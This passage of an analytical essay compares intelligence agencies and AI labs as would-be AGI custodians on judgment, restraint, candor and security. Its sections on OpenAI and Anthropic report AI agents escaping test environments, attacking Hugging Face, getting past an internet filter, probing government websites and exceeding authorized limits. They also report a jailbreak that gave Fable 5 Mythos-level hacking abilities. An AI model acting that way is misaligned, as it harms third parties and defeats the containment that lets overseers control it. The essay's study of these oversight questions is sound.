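Judgment covers estimating risks, acting on the estimates and revising them, and an institution can be good at one of these and bad at another. It may correctly estimate that an accident is unlikely and still spend so much on preventing it that it neglects a likelier one. A custodian of AGI would have to estimate whether its next model will stay within the limits set for it, how close a foreign rival is to building something similar, and what would be lost by waiting.

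Experts don't necessarily have good judgment. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues, analyzed a tournament in which 743 people made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events in world politics. Those who knew more about politics did better, but so did those who were more open-minded, had some training in probability or updated their forecasts often. Knowledge also helps on some questions and not on others. *Long range subjective probability* (2016), which covers forecasts up to 25 years ahead, found that specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not which borders would move. A lab that understands its own models thoroughly might therefore be no better than anyone else at predicting what the Chinese government will do.

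A single outcome is weak evidence about a custodian's judgment, because a reckless release may do no harm and a careful custodian may suffer an accident that it had rightly thought unlikely. To assess that judgment, outsiders need either many outcomes or a record of the custodian's reasoning.

Judgment also differs from values. Two people who agree that releasing a model carries a 1 percent chance of disaster may disagree about whether the benefits justify it, without either misjudging the risk. When a lab's executives call a risk acceptable, outsiders often can't tell whether the executives think it is small or are willing to take a large one.

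### Scoring forecasts

Researchers usually score forecasts with the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. The forecaster gives each event a probability f between 0 and 1. The outcome o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Over N forecasts, the score is the average squared gap between the two:

B = (1/N) Σ (f − o)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave each event and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and zero is perfect. Suppose three of four possible events happen. A forecaster who gave each a 90 percent chance scores (0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.81) / 4 = 0.21. One who gave each a 75 percent chance scores (3 × 0.0625 + 0.5625) / 4, or about 0.19. Neither forecaster could tell which event would fail to happen, but the second did better because her 75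 percent matched how often the events occurred, which forecasters call calibration. Someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25 whatever happens, so anyone with a higher score would have done better by answering 50 percent every time.

The agencies have rarely kept such scores. Abbot Smith, a senior CIA estimator during the Cold War, once tried to calculate how often the agencies' national estimates had been right. He recalled in *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates* that this "proved to be impossible."

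### What intelligence analysts got right

The results most favorable to the agencies come from Canada. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 forecasts about the Middle East and Africa that 15 analysts in a Canadian government unit made between 2005 and 2011. In internal versions of their reports, the analysts gave each forecast a numerical probability, such as 1 in 10 for "very unlikely." Experts from outside the unit then checked the outcomes.

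The analysts' mean Brier score was 0.074. Someone who always gave the rate at which such events occur would have scored 0.24. The analysts were on the correct side of 50 percent in 94 percent of cases. Their main fault was underconfidence, especially on the harder questions and those that mattered most to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes excluded forecasts that were too vague to check or had no number attached. Adding these back under neutral assumptions raised the score to at most 0.097.

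In their reply, *Judging political judgment*, Tetlock and Mellers (2014) asked how hard the questions had been. About 96 percent of the forecasts covered periods of less than a year, and more than half earned nearly perfect scores, which suggests that many of the answers were fairly obvious. The experts who rated the questions' difficulty did so afterward, when they could have known the answers. The best teams in Tetlock's own tournament, who were not professional analysts, scored about as well over similar periods. In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes later examined 3,622 forecasts and again found good calibration and underconfidence, and no support for the idea that easy topics explained the analysts' success.

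Tetlock and Mellers also object that the Brier score treats missing a catastrophe like any other mistake, and this objection matters more for AGI. If one of 100 international crises ends in a world war, a forecaster who gave every crisis a zero chance of war scores 0.01. Another who gave each a 20 percent chance scores 0.046, more than four times worse, although only she had allowed for the war. A custodian that always predicted its AI would behave could earn an excellent score for years before the AI misbehaved.

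### Officials answering quickly

Unlike the Canadian analysts, whose managers and colleagues checked their work, senior officials often decide without such checks. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, tested 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, most of them students at advanced military colleges. The officials estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true. One statement was that NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined.

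The officials were badly overconfident. When they gave a statement a 90 percent chance of being true, it was true 57 percent of the time. Even when they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score, on which lower is better, was 0.280. Answering 50 percent every time would have scored 0.25, and 68 percent of the officials did worse than that. The statements they thought likelier were true more often, so they did know something, but their overconfidence canceled out the benefit.

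The officials Friedman surveyed also tended to overestimate the chance of whatever possibility the question named. He asked some of them for the chance that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram, and others for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more than ISIS. The two averages should add up to 100 percent. Over 280 such questions, they added up to 110 percent. An official who asks only whether China is about to overtake the United States in AI is therefore likely to get too high an estimate, even when he makes the estimate himself.

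The survey measured quick reactions, and officials put less effort into it than they would into a real decision. Most of the questions concerned current facts, although officials did even worse on forecasts. Their overconfidence was also easy to reduce. Officials who spent about two minutes reading about earlier participants' errors averaged 0.274, against 0.291 for those who did not. The problem is not limited to governments. Friedman recruited 775 people to take the same survey as one of his American classes, and they did about as badly. Nobody has published a comparable test of lab employees, and there is no obvious reason to expect them to do better.

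Slow, reviewed analysis can be well calibrated even when the instincts of the people who act on it are not. An AGI crisis might leave little time for such analysis.

Neither study covers an unprecedented technology. An analyst who wants to know whether two countries will go to war can start from how often such countries have fought before, but she has no similar record for estimating the chance that an AGI will deceive its custodian. Good calibration on Middle Eastern politics is some evidence of careful habits, but weak evidence that an analyst can estimate that chance.

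### The Iraq estimate of 2002

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program, had biological weapons and probably had up to 500 metric tons of chemical weapons. After the invasion, investigators found no evidence of a revived nuclear program, no biological stockpiles and no substantial chemical ones. President George W. Bush appointed the WMD Commission to explain the failure, and its *Case Study* describes in detail how the agencies reasoned.

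Being wrong doesn't by itself prove bad judgment. The agencies had only "moderate confidence" in the nuclear claim, and a well-calibrated forecaster who gives many claims a 70 percent chance will be wrong on about three in ten. But the commission also faulted the agencies' reasoning. The nuclear claim rested mainly on aluminum tubes Iraq was trying to buy. The CIA thought they were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The Department of Energy, home of the government's nuclear experts, and the State Department's intelligence bureau thought they were for rockets. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said the new tubes were for rockets too, analysts called this a cover story, which is a way of reasoning that can explain away any evidence against a theory.

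The Energy Department's position shows that technical expertise does not guarantee good judgment. Its specialists were right about the tubes, but the department still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, because of other evidence that also turned out to be wrong. Only the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented from that conclusion.

The agencies also failed to revise their estimate. Inspectors returned to Iraq late in 2002, and the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that the tubes were probably for rockets, but the CIA held to its view. Serious doubts had also arisen about an informant code-named Curveball, who had invented nearly all the evidence for mobile biological weapons plants. Nobody passed those doubts to Secretary of State Colin Powell before he presented the case for war to the United Nations.

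The agencies made this mistake partly because they had made the opposite one before. In November 1990 they judged that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War they learned that Iraq had been much closer, and in 2002 analysts feared a second surprise. Tetlock and Mellers describe this as the crudest way for an organization to learn. After a public failure, the organization changes how readily it raises the alarm but gets no better at telling real threats from false ones.

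Political influence is harder to assess. The commission found no evidence that officials had pressured analysts, but the Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) treats the sudden shift between earlier assessments and the 2002 estimate as suggestive of pressure, though not proof. Kerr's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (2004) reports that the Senate Intelligence Committee found the estimate's main judgments either overstated or unsupported by the underlying reports. If analysts had leaned toward what their superiors wanted, training in probability would not have helped much.

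Other nuclear estimates were better. Miller (2021) examined almost 200 American assessments of other countries' nuclear intentions from 1957 to 1966. Nearly 80 percent of those he could test were correct. The assessments were highly inaccurate in the late 1950s but highly accurate in the 1960s, which he attributes to learning from early failures. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies* compares American, British and West German assessments of India and Argentina, and concludes that the agencies did not habitually exaggerate the danger except when they expected an arms race.

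That exception matters because many officials already describe AGI as a race with China. In Aschenbrenner's example of the three-month delay, agencies would report on China's progress under the conditions in which they are most likely to exaggerate it.

### What lab leaders predicted

No one has scored lab leaders' forecasts the way Mandel and Barnes scored those of analysts. The leaders rarely give probabilities or define exactly what would make a forecast correct. But some of their forecasts include dates and are specific enough to check. The examples below are well known but not a representative sample.

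| Who and when | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2019 | Its text generator GPT-2 could be misused on a large scale, so it withheld the full version | It released the full version that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse |
| Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, January 2022 | A model trained only on text would never learn that pushing a table moves the objects on it | Within about a year, chatbots were answering such questions correctly |
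| Dario Amodei, July 2023 | In two to three years, AI could let many more people carry out large biological attacks | By 2026 Anthropic thought its best model could help well-resourced attackers, but the effect on amateurs was unclear |
| Elon Musk, March 2024 | AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 | No system met that description by the end of 2025 |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI would write 90 percent of code in three to six months, and nearly all of it within a year | Claude wrote more than 80 percent of Anthropic's own code in May 2026 |
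| OpenAI, October 2025 | It would have an AI research intern by September 2026 | It announced one on September 6, 2026 |

Amodei's coding forecast was far too optimistic about timing, but the trend he described was real. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) says that Claude's share of the company's code was in the low single digits, in percent, before February 2025. Fourteen months after his forecast, the company was close to the level he had expected within six months. A forecast of little change would have been further off.

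OpenAI's forecast came true on time, but the company set the target, controlled the work and judged the result. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026) reported that more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed human intervention.

Lab leaders have also underestimated growth. Clubic, a French technology site, reported in May 2026 that Anthropic had planned its computing capacity for tenfold growth in a year. According to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, revenue and usage grew about eightyfold on an annualized basis in the first quarter.

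Bold forecasts help labs attract investors and recruits, which may be one reason several of these dates were too early. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, is unusual in having given a probability, about 50 percent for human-level AI by 2028. But a 50 percent forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not the event happens, so even this one will provide little evidence about his judgment.

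The labs' most important estimates in 2026 were about their own models, not public predictions. OpenAI assumed that its agents could not get out of their test environment, and Anthropic had to raise its estimate of the risk from misaligned models after the summer's incidents. OpenAI had overestimated how much harm outsiders would do with GPT-2, but seven years later it underestimated what its own agents could do under its supervision, which is a more serious mistake for a custodian.

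### Anthropic's pledge and OpenAI's pauses

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, committed the company to pausing training if its models' abilities outran its safety measures. The version that took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that commitment. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones will set the pace.

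This may have been a sensible revision. The pledge had more value if rivals and governments adopted similar limits, and by 2026 that looked unlikely. But a promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic knew in 2023 that it would have competitors. It gave up the promise as its models were approaching the dangers the promise was meant to address.

Anthropic's later actions support its stated reason to some extent. In August it paused its riskier training, though no pledge required it to. In September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for labs and governments to coordinate the pace of development. Someone who thinks stopping alone is useless should want others to stop too. But a leading company also benefits when its rivals agree to slow down, so the essay is only modest evidence of sincerity.

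OpenAI's pauses followed accidents. On August 18, about four weeks after tracing the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, OpenAI said it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. In this kind of training, a model learns by trial and reward. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI says it also held back its largest planned training run until August 28.

OpenAI's estimate of the next model's dangers proved more accurate. On August 7 it warned that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, its coming flagship, would reach "Critical," the top level for hacking ability on its risk scale. On September 1 it confirmed that Astra had reached that level. Two days later it began a limited release, in which only a small group of testers had access to the model's full hacking abilities.

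On September 20, an agent in a training run got past an internet filter and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run. By September 25 it had said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools such as web browsers, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites.

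The August pause was a reasonable response to the attack. But OpenAI restarted its largest run on August 28, presumably because it thought its safeguards were now good enough, and another agent evaded them 23 days later. The second pause was broader, and OpenAI said it would resume only when confident in additional safeguards. It had become more careful, though a more cautious company might have done so after the first escape.

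The shelved release is better evidence of good judgment. Reuters reported in September 2026 (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*) that OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized limits in internal tests. This time the company acted on a test result before the public had the model, even though it was reportedly trying to raise at least $30 billion and a new flagship would have been useful.

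OpenAI may have had less flattering reasons to withhold the model. Several governments were investigating the company, so another accident would have been unusually damaging. A model that exceeds its instructions is also a poor product, and a company could withhold it for commercial reasons alone. These explanations don't make the decision wrong, but they make it weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do if a dangerous model were obedient, popular and ahead of its rivals.

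Counting pauses is a bad way to compare custodians, because a lab that never pauses may be reckless or may have prepared so well that it never needs to. It is more useful to know whether the lab named the warning sign in advance, and whether it stopped before or after someone got hurt. The public cannot judge the agencies this way, because none has disclosed pausing an advanced AI project, and secrecy might hide a pause.

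### Eighteen days without Fable 5

The two sides have publicly judged the same facts at least once. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known use of export controls on a particular advanced AI model.

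The government was reacting to a reported jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Fable was a version of Mythos with extra safeguards that limited its usefulness for hacking. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models* (Gold, 2026) reports that, according to the government, a trusted partner had found a way to give Fable the abilities of Mythos. CNN learned that the partner was Amazon. If the government was right, anyone with an account could have used one of the most powerful hacking tools.

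Anthropic thought the finding was minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the letter gave no specific details and that the company had received only verbal evidence. Anthropic reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order. The technique was essentially to ask Fable to read a body of code and fix its flaws. According to the company, the demonstration found a few simple, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without any bypass.

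Anthropic said that testers, including the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute, had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before its release without finding a jailbreak that worked broadly. It expected someone to find one eventually and relied on monitoring to catch abuse quickly. It argued that almost no new model could be released if the government applied the same standard to every lab.

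Much of this disagreement was factual. Testers could have run the same technique on harder targets and compared Fable's results with those of Mythos and GPT-5.5. The bypass added little danger if Fable found only what GPT-5.5 could find, but the government was right to worry if Fable found what only Mythos could. Neither side published such a comparison. Amazon's role makes the report harder to dismiss, because Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and had little to gain from embarrassing it. The UK institute's July tests, in which Mythos 5 attacked real targets, support the government's view that the underlying model was dangerous, but they did not involve the bypass.

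The government's case is weaker on proportion. An order based on nationality did not match the danger, because an American criminal can use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign one. It also locked out foreign employees at the company best placed to fix the problem. The government may have chosen export controls because it had no better legal tool, and Anthropic itself said that officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair process set out in law. Officials had also tried gentler means. Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release* cites a report that the administration had tried to stop the release beforehand. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Amodei had resisted a request to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

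On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a selected group, which Bove puts at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate on procedures for current and future models, and report malicious activity to the government (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls. On the same day, the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, compared the most advanced AI models to nuclear weapons.

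Several explanations fit that ending. The government may have learned that the flaw was minor, Anthropic may have reduced the risk, or officials may have wanted the company's cooperation and settled once they had it. Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, also had reasons not to prolong the fight. The absence of a disaster proves little, because nobody could use Fable for most of the period. Politics probably wasn't the government's only motive, since it also asked OpenAI, with which it was on much better terms, to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners.

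The Commerce Department issued the order, so it is only indirect evidence of how the NSA or the Pentagon would judge a similar report. It does show that officials will act on alarming information about a model before they have settled how alarming it is, and will reverse themselves within weeks. If the bypass had been as bad as they feared, their haste would have looked like good judgment, and Anthropic would have looked reckless for keeping the model on sale.

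### How the two sides tend to err

Neither the agencies nor the labs have earned much confidence in their estimates of AGI risk. The agencies' skill at estimating risks is better documented, but the evidence comes from a Canadian unit and covers forecasts of foreign events within about a year. The labs know AI better and have been roughly right about the direction of progress, though not the dates. Yet both OpenAI and Anthropic misjudged whether their agents would reach the outside world, which is one of the first things a custodian needs to get right.

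The labs have been slightly better than the government at acting in proportion to risk, mainly because of GPT-6.1 Astra. Otherwise they have tended to go ahead until something went wrong and then stop. The government tends to raise the alarm first and ask for details later, as it did with Fable. When the alarm concerns a model, this habit does fairly little harm. The June order led to 18 days of lost access and a good deal of irritation. A false alarm about a rival could be much worse, because it would give the custodian a reason to skip its own safety work.

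The labs' clearest lead is in revising their judgments. OpenAI changed its plans within days of the September escape, while the CIA held to its view of the aluminum tubes for months after inspectors contradicted it. The labs move faster partly because they have fewer people to consult, which also makes it easier for them to abandon a promise, as Anthropic did in February.

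## Whether the four qualities are separate

Comparing the agencies and the labs on four qualities makes sense only if an institution can be strong in one and weak in another. If each institution were equally good or bad on all four, one overall grade would be enough, and it would be odd for each side to have its own strengths.

Two qualities are separate if an institution can have either one without the other. Medical knowledge and surgical competence fail this test because a doctor can have the first without the second, but nobody can be a competent surgeon without medical knowledge. Real cases are better evidence than invented ones, which show only that a combination is conceivable.

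| Pair | The first without the second | The second without the first |
|---|---|---|
| Security competence and restraint | The NSA hid its collection of private telegrams for almost 30 years | Anthropic refused the Pentagon's surveillance terms, but outsiders got into Mythos Preview that April |
| Security competence and candor | The National Reconnaissance Office kept its satellites secret and left senators in the dark about its headquarters | OpenAI told New South Wales about its agent's breach within 48 hours |
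| Security competence and judgment | Constructed: a custodian that no spy can penetrate exaggerates its rivals' progress | Anthropic recognized that it could not stop a determined state |
| Restraint and candor | Constructed: an agency never spies on citizens but lets nobody check | China openly requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" |
| Restraint and judgment | Anthropic held out against the Pentagon but missed its models' break-ins | The Stasi gave East Germany's leaders fairly accurate reports of public discontent in 1989 |
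| Candor and judgment | Anthropic published an estimate of its models' risk that it later had to raise | Exxon's scientists predicted global warming well while the company cast doubt on it |

Some of these cases are weaker than others. The NSA hid the telegrams from the American public, which is easier than keeping weights from a foreign intelligence service. In 1994 members of the Senate Intelligence Committee complained that the satellite office had not properly told them about a headquarters complex costing more than $300 million, but a Pentagon and CIA review found careless budgeting and no intent to deceive.

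The Exxon case is the clearest. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) found that 63 to 83 percent of the forecasts the company's scientists made or reported between 1977 and 2003 were accurate. The company's public statements meanwhile stressed how uncertain the science was.

### Where the test fails

Security competence and judgment overlap. A custodian has to decide which attackers to prepare for and how much to spend on each, which requires estimating risk. It could have excellent guards and still misjudge a foreign rival, as in the constructed case. But it could not be good at security if it were hopeless at estimating threats to itself, unless someone else did the estimating.

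The qualities overlap most in containment. Deciding whether an AI agent can escape a test environment takes both engineering and judgment about the agent. OpenAI's failure to foresee the attack on Hugging Face therefore counts against both its security competence and its judgment. Adding up separate scores for the qualities would count what was largely one mistake twice.

Candor also needs some competence, because a custodian can't report what it hasn't noticed. Anthropic told the public about its three break-ins only after it went looking for them.

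Restraint and candor are separate ideas, but the evidence for them is hard to separate. Outsiders would need an agency's records to know that it had shown restraint, and an agency that opens its records is being candid. Auditors and a court counted the FBI's improper searches, and without those counts Americans would not know that the searches had become rarer.

Aristotle argued in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that the virtues can't be separate, because nobody fully has any of them without practical wisdom, the ability to see what a situation calls for, and anyone with practical wisdom has them all. Among the four qualities, judgment plays the part of practical wisdom. An official who badly overrates a domestic threat may spy on citizens in good faith, as the FBI analyst who searched for 19,000 campaign donors may have done. But Aristotle was writing about persons. An institution can make up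 for an analyst's poor judgment by requiring a lawyer to approve the search, and one of its offices can be honest while another isn't, so mixed records are easier to find in institutions than his argument suggests.

### What people see when they rate institutions

Psychologists have studied whether the public tells such qualities apart. They mainly use factor analysis, a method for finding a small number of underlying attitudes that would explain why certain survey answers go together. If people who call the police skilled almost always call them honest too, the two answers may reflect a single attitude.

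Grimmelikhuijsen and Knies (2017) developed a short questionnaire that separates the competence, benevolence and integrity of government organizations. PytlikZillig, Hamm and colleagues (2016), in *The Dimensionality of Trust-Relevant Constructs in Four Institutional Domains*, tested up to 12 attitudes at once in four surveys. They asked 702 students about the local police, 890 residents of Lincoln, Nebraska, about their city government, 645 rural landowners about the state's wildlife agency, and 399 Americans about their own state governments.

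Among the models planned for comparison, the one that treated every attitude as separate fitted the answers best in all four surveys. But the attitudes were often so closely related that knowing one was nearly enough to predict the others. The correlation between perceived competence and perceived honesty was 0.915 in the Lincoln survey but only 0.611 in the state government survey (1 is a perfect correlation).

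One likely reason for the difference is that the last group rated many different governments, while everyone in the other surveys rated the same institution. Rating a single institution hides some distinctions, as PytlikZillig and colleagues point out. Suppose three people score a police force on competence and care, giving it 6 and 4, 5 and 3, and 4 and 2. The two scores are perfectly correlated, even though all three people rate the force higher on competence than on care.

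Newer work gives more weight to an overall impression. For *A general factor for trust?*, Mancini, Moroney and Howieson (2025) had 588 adults in Australia and New Zealand rate their local police and someone they knew well. Among the simpler models, the one with separate attitudes again fitted best. But when the researchers added a general attitude of trust, it helped explain the answers to every question. The separate attitudes still helped explain ratings of the police, and to a lesser extent ratings of the person. The results therefore depended on whom people were rating, though one police force per respondent is a narrow basis for conclusions about institutions in general.

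Competence seems somewhat separate from the other qualities. *I Think You Are Trustworthy, Need I Say More?* found that, in ratings of workplace supervisors, benevolence and integrity were more closely tied to the general impression than ability was. None of these surveys settles whether people distinguish judgment from other skills. *Development and validation of the Trust in Government measure (TGM)*, for example, lists judgment as one element of competence.

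The overall impression can also distort how people see particular traits, which is called the halo effect. For *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) showed 118 students a filmed interview with a Belgian instructor who spoke English with a strong accent. Half saw him act warmly toward his students, and half saw him act coldly. Those who saw the warm version liked him much more and also found his looks, mannerisms and accent more appealing. Another 34 students watched the films without sound and rated his looks and mannerisms almost the same in both versions, so what he said had changed how people judged his appearance.

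The students didn't notice this. Most denied that liking him had affected their other ratings, and those who saw the cold version thought his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less. Someone who admires Anthropic for refusing the Pentagon could likewise come to think its weights are safe, and someone appalled by COINTELPRO could come to think the NSA is careless with secrets, without either knowing why.

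Blurred perceptions of this kind don't show that the qualities are the same. The instructor's accent was distinct from his warmth, however the students perceived it. Correlated ratings don't prove a halo effect either, as Nisbett and Wilson note, because the traits may really go together. To find out whether they do, researchers would have to measure the institutions without relying on people's opinions. They could start by counting thefts, improper searches and late reports, though a halo can still sway how readers interpret an ambiguous case, such as Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause.

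### Kokotajlo's argument against secret AGI

Even separate qualities can conflict. Secrecy protects a system from spies, but it also keeps information from people who might catch a mistake or an abuse. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, makes the most developed argument about this conflict in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025).

He expects that the leaders of the first AGI project will try to hide it for months while using it to build better systems, because they will fear a public backlash, faster racing by their competitors and a government shutdown. He thinks they will tell the White House anyway, because a president who knows the secret will see a whistleblower as a traitor. That leaves a few dozen people to work out whether the system can be trusted, and a similarly small group to decide which of their warnings to take seriously. Bringing in outside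 experts would help, but any of them could leak the secret.

Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result is a superhuman system that its makers wrongly believe is following their intentions. If the system does follow them, the same few people could use it to take over the government. In his account, a measure meant to improve security weakens candor, judgment and restraint.

He used to think openness was the greater danger because it would make rivals race harder. He changed his mind because he thinks they are already racing about as hard as they can, and that China will find out what is happening whether or not Americans do. His compromise keeps the weights secure but opens most other things. Once a model passed certain scores, its developer would have to publish how capable its best internal systems were. At least ten thousand outside researchers would get monitored access to the models it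 uses internally. The developer would also publish a safety case, a written argument for why the system is not endangering people, and let employees criticize it in public. He estimates that this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking for problems, though the same small group would still make the decisions.

The argument about who does the checking is convincing. Anthropic found its own models' break-ins only after OpenAI's trouble became public, so one lab's disclosure improved another's security. But having ten thousand users also creates more opportunities for someone to steal a password or train a rival model on the answers. Kokotajlo accepts that there are drawbacks but thinks people exaggerate them, because foreign spies will already know much of what a lab publishes. That is plausible for a model's capabilities but a guess for the rest, since nobody outside the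 intelligence services knows how much China has taken.

A commenter under the essay doubts that openness would spread power. The commenter argues that whoever sets the system's goals will hold the power, and that if its developers told the public, the president would take control. This is a serious objection to Kokotajlo's hopes for democracy, but not to his argument that more people should look for mistakes.

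### What the Manhattan Project hid from Congress

Kokotajlo says that the Manhattan Project hid from Congress partly because it feared losing its funding. He cites no source, but there is some historical evidence for this. The Army hid the project's cost, about $2 billion, in vague lines of its wartime budget. In June 1943 Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste in war spending, began asking about a huge plant in Washington State. Secretary of War Henry Stimson asked him to stop, and he did. In 1944 Stimson and his colleagues told a handful of House and Senate leaders about the bomb, mainly to get the next appropriation through without questions.

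In March 1945 James Byrnes, who ran the government's war mobilization office, warned Roosevelt that the atomic bomb project would face relentless investigation if it failed. He suggested having a few outside scientists review it. Stimson thought the idea rather silly and answered with a list of the eminent scientists already working on the bomb. The list showed that the project had expertise, but it didn't address Byrnes's request for an independent review.

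The secrecy did not ruin the project's technical judgment. Before the first test, its physicists correctly concluded that the explosion would not set fire to the atmosphere. But in 1954, the weapons laboratory's Castle Bravo bomb exploded with about two and a half times the expected force because its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would add almost nothing to the yield. Fallout sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Outside reviewers might have made the same assumption, so the accident is only weak evidence against secrecy.

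As Kokotajlo points out, the project also kept its secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union, the main target of the secrecy. The secrecy may still have helped, since looser rules might have let the Soviets learn more or learn it sooner. But keeping overseers out gave less protection than the officials who did it supposed.

### Whether cleared overseers solve the problem

Defenders of a secret project can reply that a custodian could give a few overseers security clearances and tell them everything. A committee of eighteen members of Congress adds little to the risk of theft when thousands of employees already know part of the secret. The United States chose roughly this arrangement after the Second World War, when it set up the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, and still uses it for the intelligence agencies.

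The reply works best against the charge that secrecy must mean concealment. Overseers mostly need test results, incident reports and a list of who is using the system for what, while a thief mostly wants the weights and the techniques for training them. The two sets of information overlap little, except in reports on security flaws, which would help both overseers and thieves. A custodian could therefore be much more candid than the Manhattan Project with little loss of security.

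A security clearance does not give an overseer expertise. In 2003 Vice President Dick Cheney briefed Senator John D. Rockefeller IV, the senior Democrat on the intelligence committee, on the NSA's warrantless surveillance. Rockefeller could not discuss it with his staff or a lawyer. In a handwritten letter, he told Cheney that he was neither a technician nor an attorney and did not feel able to evaluate the program fully, let alone endorse it. He kept a copy but could do little else. An overseer in his position would find it even harder to evaluate a report on an AGI's hidden goals.

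Cleared scientists would do better, and the government has some experience with them. Since 1960 the JASON group, made up mostly of academics, has advised the Pentagon on secret technical questions. Such arrangements can be fragile. In 2019 the Pentagon dropped the contract that paid for the group, and the nuclear weapons agency had to fund it instead. Cleared overseers can also grow too close to what they oversee. Critics came to see the Joint Committee as a promoter of nuclear power, and Congress abolished it in 1977.

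Giving security clearances to a few hundred independent experts, with a budget the custodian does not control, would address much of Kokotajlo's worry about judgment. It would do less to address his worry about power, because the president who might misuse the system would also ultimately control who gets a clearance.

### Vetting out the dissenters

Judgment depends on someone being able to say that the plan is wrong, and the vetting that protects against spies can remove such people. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, opposed a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb in 1949. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission revoked his clearance. Its decision cited his character and his associations with communists, but his opposition to the bomb was among the original charges. Colleagues who watched this had good reason to keep quiet about their own doubts. In 2022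 the Energy Department voided the decision because the process had been flawed.

Compartments, which limit each person to the secrets needed for their job, can also keep dissent from decision-makers without any ill will. In July 1945 Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues in Chicago signed a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb on Japan before the country had heard and refused detailed terms of surrender. The petition went through Army channels and never reached him, so he decided without knowing that some of the project's own scientists disagreed. Serious doubts about the informant Curveball were held up in much the same way before the Iraq war.

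A lab has fewer compartments, but it has other ways of silencing people, as OpenAI's old exit agreements show. Kokotajlo predicts that labs will also split into isolated teams as their security improves. If he is right, labs revise their judgments quickly partly because they are less secure, and they will lose some of that speed as they tighten security. An internal channel for taking dissent directly to cleared overseers would limit the damage, but only if it protected the people who used it.

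### Causes that move all four

Separate qualities can still rise and fall together if they share a cause, most obviously an institution's leadership. In 2025 a single administration weakened several checks on the agencies' restraint and candor, and its senior officials showed poor security in their group chat about Yemen, all within months. The same few people could affect every quality, though these events don't prove that one attitude lay behind them.

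Political pressure affects the four qualities more selectively. It can push an agency to exaggerate a foreign threat and hide its doubts from Congress without weakening its security. Commercial racing affects more of them. A lab that fears losing its lead has a reason to put off security work, test for less time and abandon promises to pause, and it may also disclose less. Racing gives it little reason to spy on its users, though a desperate company might sell what it knows about them.

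A shock can also improve several qualities at once. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began monitoring its agents in real time during training, reported the New South Wales breach much faster than the Medicare one, and shelved a model that did not stay within its limits. Containment, candor and judgment all seem to have improved within about three months. The attack had little bearing on restraint.

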